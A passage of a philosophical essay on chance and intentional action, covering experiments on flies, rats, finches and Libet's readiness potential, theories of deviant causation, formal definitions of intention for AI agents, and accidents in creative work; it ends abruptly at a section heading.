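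Brembs also thinks behaviour can be spontaneous whether or not it is determined, and he seems right, since the biologist's sense of "spontaneous" never required an undetermined event. But a turn can be spontaneous without being intentional. Maye and colleagues assume that their flies were trying to escape, which would give the turns a purpose, but they didn't test that assumption.

### Rats that stop looking for patterns

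Ruth tossed a coin in matching pennies so that the stallholder couldn't guess her next move. *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues, 2014) tested whether rats could make themselves unpredictable too. A rat chose between a left and a right opening while a computer predicted its choice from its earlier behaviour. The rat got a reward only if the prediction was wrong, so choosing at random would earn one about half the time.

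The researchers wrote three programs to predict the rats' choices. Against the weakest, the rats earned a reward on 41.6 per cent of trials in the first session. Some later reached 60 per cent, which is more than random choice would earn, so they must have learned something about the program and anticipated its predictions. The strongest program combined many weak patterns in a rat's choices into one good prediction. Rats that faced it made much more varied choices and came to earn a reward on about 48 per cent of trials.

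These rats might still have been following some complicated strategy. To find out, the researchers switched them, without any signal, to a task where the sequence left-left-right always earned a reward. A rat that repeated the sequence would get a reward on 33 per cent of trials, and one that chose at random on about 16 per cent. By the third session, eight rats that had played the middle program were getting a reward on nearly 24 per cent of trials, but sixteen that had played the strongest were getting one on only 14.5 per cent. In the first session, these sixteen had produced the winning sequence about as often as the others, but they didn't learn from it and seemed to have begun ignoring the results of their choices.

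The researchers traced this change to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain that probably helps an animal keep track of the rules it is facing. Silencing the region with a drug made no detectable difference to rats playing the strongest program. It made the choices of rats playing the middle one more varied and raised their reward rate from 44.5 to 47.6 per cent, because their attempts to outwit the program had been losing them rewards.

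Noradrenaline (the norepinephrine that Potter describes) seems to act as the switch. It reaches the region from a cluster of brainstem cells called the locus coeruleus. When the researchers strengthened this input in five rats that had played the middle program, the rats failed to learn left-left-right. When they weakened it in five rats that had played the strongest program, the rats learned the sequence about as well as animals that had never met it. The groups were small, but strengthening and weakening the input had opposite effects, which is hard to explain as a side effect of the treatment.

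Tervo and colleagues say that no experiment could prove the rats' choices were truly random. The rats fell slightly short of 50 per cent against the strongest program, perhaps because they had a small bias or because their brains have something like an imperfect pseudo-random generator.

The variation helped the rats get what they wanted, but Ruth also decided to follow the coin and could say why. The experiment doesn't show that the rats decided to be unpredictable, and they kept choosing this way after it stopped helping them. People sometimes do something similar. According to *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure*, players of a competitive game tended to choose more randomly after a loss, and those who did this most were the least successful. The researchers add that choosing randomly may still be a safe fallback against a strong opponent.

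### Young finches practising

A young zebra finch learns its song by copying an adult. At first it sings the song differently each time, but over some weeks it settles on a good copy. Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005), in *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, suspected that a brain region called LMAN was adding the variation.

The researchers injected a drug that silences neurons into LMAN on both sides of the brain in seven young birds. When the birds began singing again, usually within an hour and a half, their songs were much more regular. The researchers scored how much each syllable varied between performances. The average score across 25 syllables fell from 0.46 to 0.26, and every syllable became less variable. The birds could still sing their songs, and the variation returned by the next day.

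They also recorded from neurons that link LMAN to the area driving the muscles used in singing. Each neuron fired differently each time the bird sang the same passage. This fits the idea that LMAN produces the variation, although LMAN might instead adjust noise that arises further along the pathway. The firing wasn't completely random, as 13 of the 17 neurons showed a slight relation to the song. The researchers suggest that LMAN may nudge the bird's attempts towards the sound it is trying to copy.

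*Bidirectional scaling of vocal variability by an avian cortico‐basal ganglia circuit* reports that increasing LMAN's activity makes song more variable. How much the song varies also depends on the bird's age and company. *A simple computational principle predicts vocal adaptation dynamics* explains that a very young finch stops babbling if LMAN is silenced. An adult male's song is more precise, and his LMAN neurons fire more regularly, when he sings to a female than when he sings alone.

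Chance seems to affect a finch's song while the bird is singing it, just as it affected Ruth's action while she was carrying it out, when her muscle jerked and she dropped the ball. The jerk only got in Ruth's way, but variation can be part of practising for a finch that is still learning, because the bird needs to make different sounds so that it can keep the ones closest to the adult's song.

### Libet's clock

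The best-known experiment on spontaneous movement in people, by Benjamin Libet, examined the timing of movements. In 1965, Kornhuber and Deecke had discovered that a slow change in voltage on the scalp, the readiness potential, begins a second or more before people move at a moment they choose. Libet wanted to know whether people are already aware of intending to move when the readiness potential begins.

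*Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) reports a test of six students, five of whom gave usable data. Each student watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. After one full circle, the student could bend the fingers or wrist of the right hand at any time. The researchers usually told students "to let the urge to act appear on its own" and not to plan it. Afterwards, students reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. The researchers averaged the voltage over 40 movements because the potential is hard to see in a single one.

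When students reported no planning, the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the reported wish to move. When they had planned some of the movements, it began about 800 milliseconds before the wish. Libet's *Unconscious cerebral initiative and the role of conscious will in voluntary action* reports that the potential began about 550 milliseconds before unplanned movements, so the wish came roughly 200 milliseconds before the movement.

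Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin to initiate a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision to act. In a passage quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Am I free?*, they suggest that the person could still consciously "veto" the movement in the time that remains.

Brembs is not persuaded that earlier brain activity takes a decision away from the person. Every thought depends on brain activity, he says, so it is no surprise to find some before a decision. He also points out that when later researchers used brain scans to predict which of two options people would choose, they were right only about 60 per cent of the time. He takes this as a sign that brains are nothing like deterministic systems. But as with the flies, the predictions might be poor only because the scans miss most of what affects the choice.

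### How drifting activity could start a movement

Libet assumed that the readiness potential shows the brain preparing for a particular movement. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offer a different explanation, which works like this:

1. The volunteer has agreed to move at some point fairly soon. This gives activity in the brain's movement areas a weak, steady push towards a threshold.
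2. Activity also leaks away, and it leaks faster the higher it gets. The push and the leak balance at a level below the threshold, so the push alone doesn't produce a movement.
3. Random fluctuations carry the activity up and down around that level.
4. Eventually a fluctuation takes it across the threshold. This commits the brain to moving now, and the movement follows about 150 milliseconds later.

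If x is the activity, I the push and k the strength of the leak, x changes over a short time Δt by (I − kx)Δt plus a random amount. Without the random part, x would settle at I/k.

Random fluctuations can produce a smooth build-up before movement because researchers line up their recordings at the moment of movement and average backwards. A coin shows the same effect, even without a push or a leak. Suppose a counter starts at 0, goes up by 1 for heads and down by 1 for tails, and a bell rings when it first reaches 3. If many runs are lined up at the bell and averaged, the average count rises towards 3 just before the bell.

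One toss before the bell, the counter must have been at 2. Two tosses before, it must have been at 1, because at 3 the bell would have rung already. Three tosses before, it was at 0 in three-quarters of the runs and at 2 in the rest, an average of 0.5.

| Tosses before the bell | Average position of the counter |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 3 |

The coin was fair throughout, but the average still climbs faster and faster towards the bell, which could be mistaken for preparation. The counter also climbed to 2 at many other times and fell back, but the average leaves out those climbs because no bell followed them. In the same way, a readiness potential could appear in an average of brain recordings even if the brain had not begun to prepare a movement half a second beforehand.

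Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task with 16 people. They set the model's three parameters to match how long people waited before moving. With those parameters unchanged, the model also closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential in the 14 people who had a measurable one. This is better evidence for the model than a fit to the potential alone, because they hadn't chosen the parameters to match the potential.

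They then added clicks at unpredictable times and asked people to press the button as fast as possible when they heard one. If activity is always drifting, it should sometimes be close to the threshold when a click comes, and people should respond faster at those times. The fastest third of responses did follow a slow change in voltage that had started before the click. People can't have been preparing to respond to a click they couldn't foresee. The researchers also left out the trials where people said they had been about to move anyway, about 4 per cent of the total.

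### What the volunteers intended

In this model, the volunteer intends to move within the next several seconds, and noise helps determine exactly when. Schurger and colleagues give the example of someone reading a newspaper who puts a cup of coffee within reach, meaning to drink it. She eventually takes a sip, but there may be no reason she takes it at that moment rather than half a second later.

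Her plan to drink the coffee doesn't specify when she will take a sip, but the sip is still intentional because it is what she meant to do. Libet's volunteers had even agreed not to choose a moment in advance. They resemble Ruth following her coin, except that they waited for an urge instead of looking at a coin.

*The performance of mind*, a paper from January 2026, similarly argues that Libet's volunteers had consciously decided to move before the readiness potential began, and that only their awareness of the exact timing came late. This seems right about the general plan, but it doesn't establish when they formed the intention to move *now*. Schurger and colleagues suggest that this happens when activity crosses the threshold, at about the time people report the urge. If so, the long gap between decision and awareness that made Libet's result so striking mostly disappears.

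Some of Libet's volunteers were occasionally surprised to find that they had moved without first noticing any urge. Anton's hokey-pokey dancer was surprised too, but the volunteers, unlike her, had agreed to make the movement. So surprise at the start of a movement doesn't by itself show that the movement was unintentional, though it makes the case less clear.

### Is it really noise?

Schurger and colleagues say their results show only that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous fluctuations. Their model treats every trial as independent, but people who waited a long time on one trial tended to wait longer on the next. Participants also slightly preferred to move when the clock hand was near the bottom of the dial. Habit or strategy may therefore influence when people move, even if the moment feels arbitrary to them. In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness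 Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, Schurger (2018) later revised the noise in the model because fluctuations in the brain tend to persist from one moment to the next.

In *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) object that the evidence for noise is only indirect. They argue that the steady push contributes more to the build-up than the fluctuations do, and that a model with no randomness during the build-up could explain the data in a similar way. Their objection means we can't tell from a model's good fit how much of the timing is due to noise, but it doesn't restore Libet's conclusion.

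Other evidence suggests that something more orderly happens before a movement. For *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) had people wait for a target on a screen. In some blocks people could skip the wait whenever they liked, and in others they skipped when told to. Brain activity became more consistent from trial to trial before both kinds of skip, especially when people chose the moment themselves. The threshold model could reproduce this only if its noise decreased before a self-chosen movement. Perhaps the brain reduces its own fluctuations as it prepares to act, in which case noise and preparation both play a part.

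In 2025, *Probing for intentions* described the meaning of the readiness potential as still contested and reported that the potential's early part doesn't reflect awareness of preparing to move. This finding fits both the threshold model, on which there may be no preparation to be aware of yet, and Libet's view that the preparation is unconscious.

Even if the threshold model is right, its noise could be determined by earlier events, as could the disturbances in a fly's brain. A libertarian about free will therefore can't learn from the experiment whether more than one outcome was possible.

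The result may not extend to more important decisions either. Schurger and colleagues suggest that fluctuations could also determine whether someone who is a little hungry and a little thirsty reaches for a muffin or the coffee. But nobody in these experiments had to choose between duty and ambition, as Kane's businesswoman does. In *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience*, Feltz, Missal and Sims (2020) report László Bernáth's argument that Libet-style experiments can't refute libertarians who restrict free will to kinds of decision the experiments don't test.

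## When is an outcome that depended on luck still intentional?

Once Ruth has settled on throwing at the can, chance can no longer affect that choice, but it can still affect what her arm does and where the ball goes. Compare three people who know what they want and get it:

- Ruth's uncle is a hopeless thrower. He aims at the can fifty times and hits it once.
- A player in a board game wants a six, rolls the die and gets one.
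- A man writes on the top sheet of a pile of paper and carbon sheets, pressing hard because he wants ten copies. He can't see the lower sheets and doesn't know whether he is succeeding, but the tenth copy turns out to be legible.

The copier example comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who thought it obvious that if the man makes ten copies, he makes them intentionally. This is a problem for Anscombe, who held that people know what they are doing when they do it intentionally. The blog post *setiya on intentional action* (2009) describes how Kieran Setiya tried to keep part of her view despite the example. Roughly, he ended up requiring only that the man believe he is doing something by which he makes the copies, such as pressing hard.

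The number of copies depends on how hard the man presses, and he presses hard in order to reach the tenth sheet. If he had wanted three copies, he could have pressed more lightly. The player, however, would have rolled the die the same way if she had wanted a two. This difference distinguishes the two cases, rather than uncertainty, since both people are unsure of success. The player rolled the die on purpose and hoped for a six, but she didn't roll a six on purpose.

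This difference doesn't depend on the odds. If the paper were thick, the copier might also have only one chance in six, and his pressing would still be what got the writing through. Most people would probably hesitate to call his success intentional if his chance were one in a million. A defender of Anscombe might hesitate sooner, and say that as long as the copier's success is uncertain, he is like someone who picks the winning lottery number, and nobody would say that person wins intentionally.

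Ruth's uncle falls somewhere in between. Aiming helps him, since with his eyes shut he might hit the can only once in a thousand throws. But he had little more control over his arm on the throw that hit than on the 49 that missed. Many philosophers therefore also require skill or control, so that people do something intentionally only if they can do it fairly reliably. It is hard to say how reliable they must be, because a good basketball player may miss half her long shots and still clearly make the others on purpose.

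### Success by the wrong route

Compatibilists say that Ruth throws on purpose if her intention produces and guides the throw. Davidson showed why it isn't enough for a state of mind to produce the right movement. He imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands go slack, and the other man falls. The climber's wish and belief have caused the movement that fulfils the wish, but he hasn't dropped the man on purpose.

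Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. It doesn't require an undetermined event, since fear might loosen a grip as predictably as a tap below the knee makes a leg kick. The climber's success is accidental because of how his wish caused the result.

A causal chain can also become deviant after the movement. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man fired on purpose and the victim died as a result, but the killing does not seem intentional.

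One repair requires the result to come about more or less as the agent planned. This rules out the pig case as intentional, because the gunman planned to kill with a bullet. The repair can't require an exact match, since few people plan every detail. If the bullet had glanced off a belt buckle and still killed the victim, most people would say the gunman killed him intentionally. But nobody has a precise rule for how far events can depart from the plan. The repair also doesn't help much with the climber, who may have had no plan beyond opening his hands.

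For the climber, philosophers have looked at how the movement itself comes about. Harry Frankfurt suggested that people act when they guide their movements, meaning they can correct them along the way. A climber who was dropping the man on purpose could tighten his grip again if he heard a shout. A related condition is that the movement must depend on what exactly the person intends. The climber's movement doesn't meet this condition, because his nerves would have opened his hands just as fast if he had intended to let the rope out slowly.

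Sensitivity also explains the difference between the copier and the player. The number of copies would have changed if the copier had intended a different number, but the number on the die did not depend on the number the player wanted.

### Another person in the chain

A movement's sensitivity to a person's intention isn't enough to make it her intentional action when someone else causes the movement. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* examines an example from Christopher Peacocke, in which a neurophysiologist reads an intention from a patient's brain and stimulates the nerves to her muscles so that her body does exactly what she intended. Her movement is sensitive to every detail of her intention, but Peacocke denies that it is her intentional action because he holds that people must originate their own actions.

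Peacocke's solution was to rule out any causal chain that runs through another person's intentions. John Bishop showed that this excludes too much. Suppose an assistant holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves. The chain runs through the assistant's intentional action, but the patient still seems to move her own arm.

Bishop thought the two cases differed in who receives feedback. When people reach for a cup, their brains use feedback about where the hand is to adjust the movement. The assistant's patient still receives this feedback, but in the other case the neurophysiologist receives it. Bishop therefore required that the agent's own brain receive the feedback if anyone's does.

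*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* gives two counterexamples. In the first, the neurophysiologist passes the information back to the patient as reliably as he passed her intention on to her muscles, so Bishop's condition no longer distinguishes him from the assistant. In the second, someone watches false images of her arm in mirrors, tries to control the arm by them, and by luck moves it just as she intended. Bishop could require the feedback to come from the movement itself, but he would then have to explain what makes information genuinely come from its source, and philosophers of knowledge have found deviant cases there too.

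Perhaps the important difference is that the neurophysiologist decides each time whether and how the patient's arm will move, while the assistant only keeps a connection open. If the neurophysiologist responded so automatically that he never considered doing anything else, it would be more tempting to see him as part of the patient's nervous system. But this difference is a matter of degree, and it doesn't give the exact conditions for intentional action that Bishop hoped to find.

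### How people judge lucky successes

Experimenters have asked whether ordinary people apply a skill condition. In *Luck and intentional action*, Quillien gave 198 people four stories written by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. In one, an expert marksman hits a bull's-eye to win a contest. In another, a poor marksman's hand slips and his shot goes wild, but it still hits the bull's-eye. The other two stories have the same difference in skill, but the man shoots and kills his aunt for her money.

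Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the man had hit the bull's-eye, or killed his aunt, intentionally. Across both stories, the average rating was 6.65 for the expert and 5.19 for the poor marksman. But skill mattered much less when the man killed his aunt than when he hit the bull's-eye. The averages imply that the poor marksman's average rating was at least 6 for killing her and less than 4.4 for hitting the bull's-eye.

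People seem to drop the skill condition when the result is bad enough. However, Guglielmo and Malle had already pointed out that a person is easier to hit than a bull's-eye, so the killing may have needed less luck. An easier target can't explain every such result. In an experiment by Thomas Nadelhoffer, a man prevents a nuclear reactor from exploding by correctly guessing a ten-digit password. There are ten billion possible passwords, but participants still judged that he had prevented the explosion intentionally.

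Factors other than skill matter in harmless cases too. Quillien describes experiments by Ericson and colleagues with machines that dispense gumballs at random. People were more willing to say that someone had intentionally got a pink gumball if most of the gumballs in the machine were pink. They were also more willing if she had chosen that machine over one with mostly grey gumballs. She was no more skilful in either case, but her choice of machine contributed to what she got.

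The real odds can matter more than what the agent believes about them. Mele and Cushman described an excellent bowler who thinks the pins are made of stone and expects to fail. The pins are ordinary, and he knocks them down. Most participants judged that he did it intentionally, which supports Davidson's view of the copier. But good odds aren't always enough. In a story by Pavese and Henne, a game-show contestant presses a button that she thinks will open one of ten doors at random. Somebody has secretly fixed it to open the winning door every time, and participants denied that she opened that door intentionally.

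Quillien proposes that people ask how strongly the agent's desire caused the result. A strong cause would still have produced the result if the circumstances had been slightly different. The expert would still have hit the target in a light breeze, but almost any change would have made the wild shot miss. When Quillien's participants rated whether the man hit the bull's-eye *because* he wanted to, their answers followed the same pattern as their ratings of intention. The causal ratings also predicted the intention ratings better than two other factors did: whether the man knew how to hit the target, and whether pulling the trigger made a hit more likely.

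The result fits Quillien's explanation but doesn't prove it, because participants may have had one overall reaction to each story and expressed it in all their answers. Know-how was also a good predictor, and Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, report experiments suggesting that luck in how someone came to have a true belief can undermine both know-how and intentional action. For example, a person might open a safe by following instructions that were right only because of a misprint. The method is reliable and she follows it with a steady hand, so she was lucky only in having the right method.

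In the oddest cases, people judge an end intentional but not the means to it. Joan wants to kill Bill, and pulls a lever that opens one of ten boxes at random. Box eight contains poison and the rest are empty. Box eight opens, and Bill dies. People tend to say that Joan intentionally killed Bill but not that she intentionally opened box eight, although neither would have happened without the other and each had a one-in-ten chance.

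Quillien's account can explain this. If Joan hadn't wanted Bill dead, she wouldn't have pulled the lever, and he would have lived. But if she had wanted to open box three, she would have pulled the same lever, and box eight might have opened anyway. So Bill's death depended on what she wanted in a way that the opening of box eight did not. Experiments like these can't settle what intentional action really is, but they make it doubtful that the ordinary concept requires a fixed amount of skill or a fixed chance of success.

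### Guaranteeing the outcome

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to apply it to machines. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define the intention with which an agent acts, as when Ruth throws in order to win a prize. They distinguish this from intentional action, and the distinction matters when an outcome depends on chance.

A simple first test is whether guaranteeing the outcome under some other action would have made that action just as good for the agent. If so, the agent intended to cause the outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys a neighbour's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. But he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend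 to destroy it.

The simple test fails when someone has several reasons for acting. Suppose a woman gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, and none of these reasons would be enough alone. Guaranteeing her the tax saving wouldn't stop her from giving, because she would still want the other two benefits. The definition therefore allows several outcomes to pass the test together, as long as all of them are necessary. If the charity also sends her a newsletter, that outcome is excluded because the others pass the test without it.

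Ward and colleagues use a causal model, which is a set of variables with rules for how each depends on others. Some facts, such as the weather, come from outside the model, and a "setting" fixes all of them at once. A setting and the agent's policy (its rule for what to do given what it knows) together determine everything else in the model. They represent chance by giving each setting a probability, so the model is the same whether the outside facts are undetermined or the agent merely doesn't know them.

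The full test works like this:

1. Compare the agent's policy with another policy it could have followed.
2. Choose some outcomes and some settings. In those settings, hold the outcomes at the values they had under the agent's actual policy.
3. Check whether the other policy would now give the agent at least as much expected utility, which is the average value of its results weighted by their probabilities.
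4. Remove every outcome and setting that the test can do without. The agent intentionally caused the outcomes that remain, in the settings that remain.

### The spy and the submarine

Ward and colleagues give the example of a spy in an enemy navy who knows whether a minefield lies to the east or the west, and signals to a submarine to go towards it. Sometimes the signal doesn't arrive, and the submarine chooses a direction at random. If it then happens to go to the minefield, they say that the spy didn't intentionally cause this.

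They don't give probabilities, but suppose there are 100 equally likely settings. The signal arrives in 80 of them. In the other 20, the submarine chooses at random, and goes to the minefield in 10. Compare the spy's policy with the opposite one, signalling the safe direction:

| | Settings where the spy's policy sends it to the minefield | Settings where the opposite policy does | Opposite policy, with the submarine's course held fixed in the 80 settings |
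|---|---|---|---|
| Signal arrives (80) | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Signal doesn't arrive (20) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 90 |

The spy's policy succeeds in 90 settings. If the submarine's course is held fixed in the 80 settings where the signal arrives, the opposite policy also succeeds in 90, so the spy would have no reason to prefer his own. The test requires all 80, because with only 79 held fixed the opposite policy would succeed in 89. Holding the course fixed in the 10 lucky settings as well would add nothing, since the submarine goes to the minefield there whatever the spy does, so the last step of the test excludes those settings. The spy therefore intentionally causes 80 of the 90 successes.

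The answer also depends on which alternative policy we choose. Suppose the spy's only alternative was to send nothing, which would leave the submarine to choose at random in every setting. It would then have gone to the minefield anyway in half of the 80 settings where the signal arrives. The test excludes those 40 too, so the spy intentionally causes only the other 40 successes. This seems wrong, because the captain received and obeyed the signal in all 80. The test depends on whether the spy's action made a difference compared with the alternative, not on how the result came about.

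The definition also implies, surprisingly, that the player who rolled a six caused it intentionally. Rolling produces a six in one of six equally likely settings, and if a six were guaranteed in that setting without a roll, not rolling would be just as good for her. Ruth's uncle likewise intentionally caused the can to fall on his one successful throw, as much as an expert would have. The definition excludes luck that operates independently of the agent's action, like the submarine's random choice, but not luck that operates through the action.

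This is less of a mistake than it seems. Ward and colleagues follow a list of requirements that Hal Ashton wrote with the law in mind. One is that an unlikely outcome can still be intended, because otherwise someone could attempt any crime that would probably fail and claim not to have intended it. The legal philosopher R. A. Duff's definition, which *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) restates, is similar. A person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants it, believes that her act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The player meets all three conditions, so it is reasonable to say that she rolled with the intention of getting a six. That is different from rolling a six intentionally, which she didn't do, and the phrase "intentionally causes" obscures the difference.

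### Intending and hoping

The definition builds on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). In that paper, an agent intends an action if it had at least one other option and none had higher expected utility. The paper's definition of intending to affect something uses nearly the same idea of a guaranteed outcome. An agent that intends to affect something intends to bring about whichever possible value of that thing would be best for the agent. A surgeon who operates on a dangerous cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but she intends only the cure, even if the patient dies.

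Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recognise that their definition is a poor fit for outcomes that depend on chance. Under it, someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the top prize, and a doctor whose operation has a 30 per cent chance of success intends to cure the patient. They think "hopes" is the better word in both cases, and add that a person may hope for any reasonably good result, such as a smaller prize, as well as the best one. But their definition doesn't specify how likely success must be for a hope to count as an intention.

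Ward and colleagues object that the best outcome may be one the agent can't influence. They imagine a program that recommends videos and earns the most when a user falls asleep with the app running. On the 2018 definition, the program intends only the viewing that occurs while a user is asleep, even though it can't make users fall asleep, and doesn't intend the ordinary viewing it does produce.

The spy example raises a similar problem. Suppose the minefield lies to the east in 60 settings out of 100 and to the west in the other 40. Always going east would take the submarine to the minefield more often than always going west, so by the 2018 definition the spy intends it to go east, even when he knows that the minefield is to the west and signals accordingly. A modeller could avoid this by replacing the submarine's direction with a variable for whether it reaches the minefield. The spy would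 then intend it to get there in every setting, including those where his signal is lost. That sensibly describes his intention before he knows whether the signal will arrive, but it doesn't separate the successes he caused from the lucky ones.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also discuss deviant chains. They say the climber didn't intend to let go because he had no other option. They give a different reason for a case from Roderick Chisholm, in which a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him is so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. They say the man didn't intend to hit the pedestrian because he thought it very unlikely that the pedestrian was his uncle and would have preferred not to hit him.

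These answers are right, but they depend mostly on judgements the modeller has to supply. A modeller who describes the climber as having no option has already decided that his hands slipped from nerves. A model that starts with a decision and follows its consequences can't show how the decision turned into a movement, which is where the causal chain went wrong in the climber's case.

### Who supplies the wants?

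Both definitions also take the agent's wants as given, in the form of a utility function. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes this point with a model of a mouse looking for cheese. Even if everyone agrees on what cheese is, they still have to decide what counts as *wanting* it. Ward and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that their definition assumes the agent has a causal model of the world and reliably makes the best choice in it. Ruth's uncle may want the can to fall without being consistent enough to meet that assumption.

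Ward and colleagues also deliberately leave out what lawyers may call indirect or oblique intent. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it doesn't aim to kill the passengers, but he is nearly certain that they will die. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds this kind of intent to the 2018 definition. It depends on how likely a side effect is, whereas someone can aim directly at a very unlikely result.

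Later work hasn't produced an agreed replacement. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition so that a system that misleads someone by accident doesn't count as deceiving them. But it judges intent by the reason for the system's design, which may be the designer's reason rather than the system's.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls a formal definition of intention an open problem, and notes that Shoham and Leyton-Brown's textbook called the attempt "the road to hell". The paper proposes a measure of the evidence for intention when an agent acts under uncertainty, which doesn't require modelling the agent's beliefs. An observer works out how likely the outcome would be if the agent did everything possible to bring it about, and how likely if it did everything possible to avoid it. The "intention quotient" is the position of the outcome's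 probability under the agent's actual behaviour on a scale between these two, with 0 for avoiding the outcome and 1 for bringing it about. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent's behaviour gave the outcome a probability of 0.7, the quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75.

A high quotient means little if the agent could hardly affect the outcome, so the observer also looks at the difference between the two probabilities. When the evidence is weak, the observer can examine how the agent would behave in similar situations, but may still not have enough evidence to decide.

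This restores the control that the other definitions left out. By pressing hard, the copier might raise the chance of ten legible copies from zero to 60 per cent. The player can raise the chance of a six to only about 17 per cent, and Ruth's uncle can raise his chance of a hit to only 2 per cent. But most people say that Joan killed Bill intentionally, even though she can raise the chance of his death to only 10 per cent, less than the player's chance of a six. They know from the story what she wanted. An observer who saw only a woman pull a lever once, with a one-in-ten chance of killing someone, would have much less evidence of what she wanted.

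## Can an agent make an accident its own afterwards?

Joan wanted Bill dead before she pulled the lever. But people sometimes discover what they want only after chance has given it to them. Suppose a painter overloads her brush, and red paint drips down a part of the canvas she meant to keep blue. She reaches for a cloth, looks again, and leaves the drip. She then repaints the sky around it and adds a second red line to balance the first. If a visitor asks whether she meant the drip to be there, she may not know what to answer.

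### What the painter intends at each step

The painter loads the brush intending to paint the edge of a roof. She has no intention about drips, so the one that runs down the canvas is an accident, even though her own hand caused it. She isn't leaving it there on purpose until she notices it. Once she sees it and puts down the cloth, she is, because she knows she could wipe it off. Painting the second line is an ordinary intentional action.

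Anscombe's question "Why?" separates these steps. If the visitor asks why she let the paint run, she can only say that she didn't know she was doing it. If he asks why she left it, she can answer, "Because the sky looked empty." His original question was ambiguous because she intends the finished painting to have a drip there but never intended to make one.

The drip also counts as chance in two ways. It came between a movement and its result when she was acting on her first intention, and it supplied an option for her second. Dennett's consideration-generator supplies ideas in much the same way, except that this option appeared on the canvas and not in her head.

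A musician can't erase a note she has played. Suppose a pianist hits an F sharp by mistake while improvising, repeats it on purpose two bars later, and builds a phrase on it. Listeners may now hear the first F sharp as the start of a theme, and they would be right, since a note's role in a piece depends partly on what follows it. Her later playing changed the note's role, but not the fact that her finger slipped. She played the first note of the theme, though not intentionally under that description.

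The pianist Herbie Hancock has often told the story of playing a badly wrong chord at a concert with Miles Davis in the 1960s. Davis responded with notes that made the chord sound right, but he couldn't make it a chord that Hancock had meant to play.

### Spontaneity and purpose in creative work

Some philosophers think that creative work always needs something its maker didn't plan. Kronfeldner (2017), in *Explaining creativity*, argues that it requires originality, which is partial independence from anything the maker might have copied, and spontaneity, which is partial independence from what the maker already knows. A potter who makes another pot with a technique she invented years ago isn't being creative, because she is following a routine, even if it is her own.

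Spontaneity in this sense involves a lack of foresight and control. People can't have a good idea at will, the way they can raise an arm. This kind of spontaneity is much weaker than Kant's absolute spontaneity, because the idea can still have causes.

Kronfeldner's example is the chemist August Kekulé, who reported that the idea of the benzene molecule as a ring came to him when he dozed off by the fire and dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. Historians doubt the story, and Kronfeldner uses it only as an illustration. Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry made it more likely that he would find the answer, but it wasn't enough. His early studies in architecture may have helped him to picture shapes, and perhaps he had visited a zoo. Neither influence had anything to do with benzene, so the idea came from outside the problem, though it still had causes.

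An undetermined event is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence of this kind. Kronfeldner points out that voting for a party wouldn't be creative even if nothing had determined the vote.

Berys Gaut argues that something new and valuable isn't a creative achievement if it came about purely by accident. The maker needs a relevant purpose, some understanding of what she is doing, and the ability to judge the result. If a cat knocked a tin of paint over a canvas overnight and the painter sold it without looking, she would deserve no credit for it, however beautiful it was. Xie (2025), in *Human Creativity and AI*, attributes a similar view to Dustin Stokes, who thinks that calling something creative praises it, and that people can't earn praise by accident.

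Xie contrasts Kronfeldner with Gaut, presenting her as denying that creation needs intention, but then suggests that the two views are complementary, because a maker's intention may shape the work at first while parts of the process run without any plan. Kronfeldner is closer to Gaut than Xie implies. She says that spontaneity doesn't exclude having a goal, and that she agrees with Gaut about this.

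The remaining question is when the purpose has to be present. Someone who works by trial and error has a goal and produces attempts on purpose, without knowing which will succeed. Other people have a problem in mind and find the solution while doing something else, as Aristotle's collector found his money. Kronfeldner calls it true serendipity when someone recognises a problem only on seeing its solution. The painter's case is like this, because she didn't know that the sky looked empty until the drip filled it.

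It seems enough for Gaut's purposes that her judgement came after the accident. Many painters let paint run and scrape most of it off, and what they keep still shows what they are after. All the direction in such a case comes from choosing what to keep. Kronfeldner makes a related point against Donald Campbell, who compared creative thought to natural selection acting on blind variation. Knowing about a problem usually makes useful ideas more likely, whereas tall trees don't make a mutation for a longer neck more likely. The drip is more like the mutation, since the emptiness of the sky didn't make it more likely.

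### Identifying with what one didn't choose

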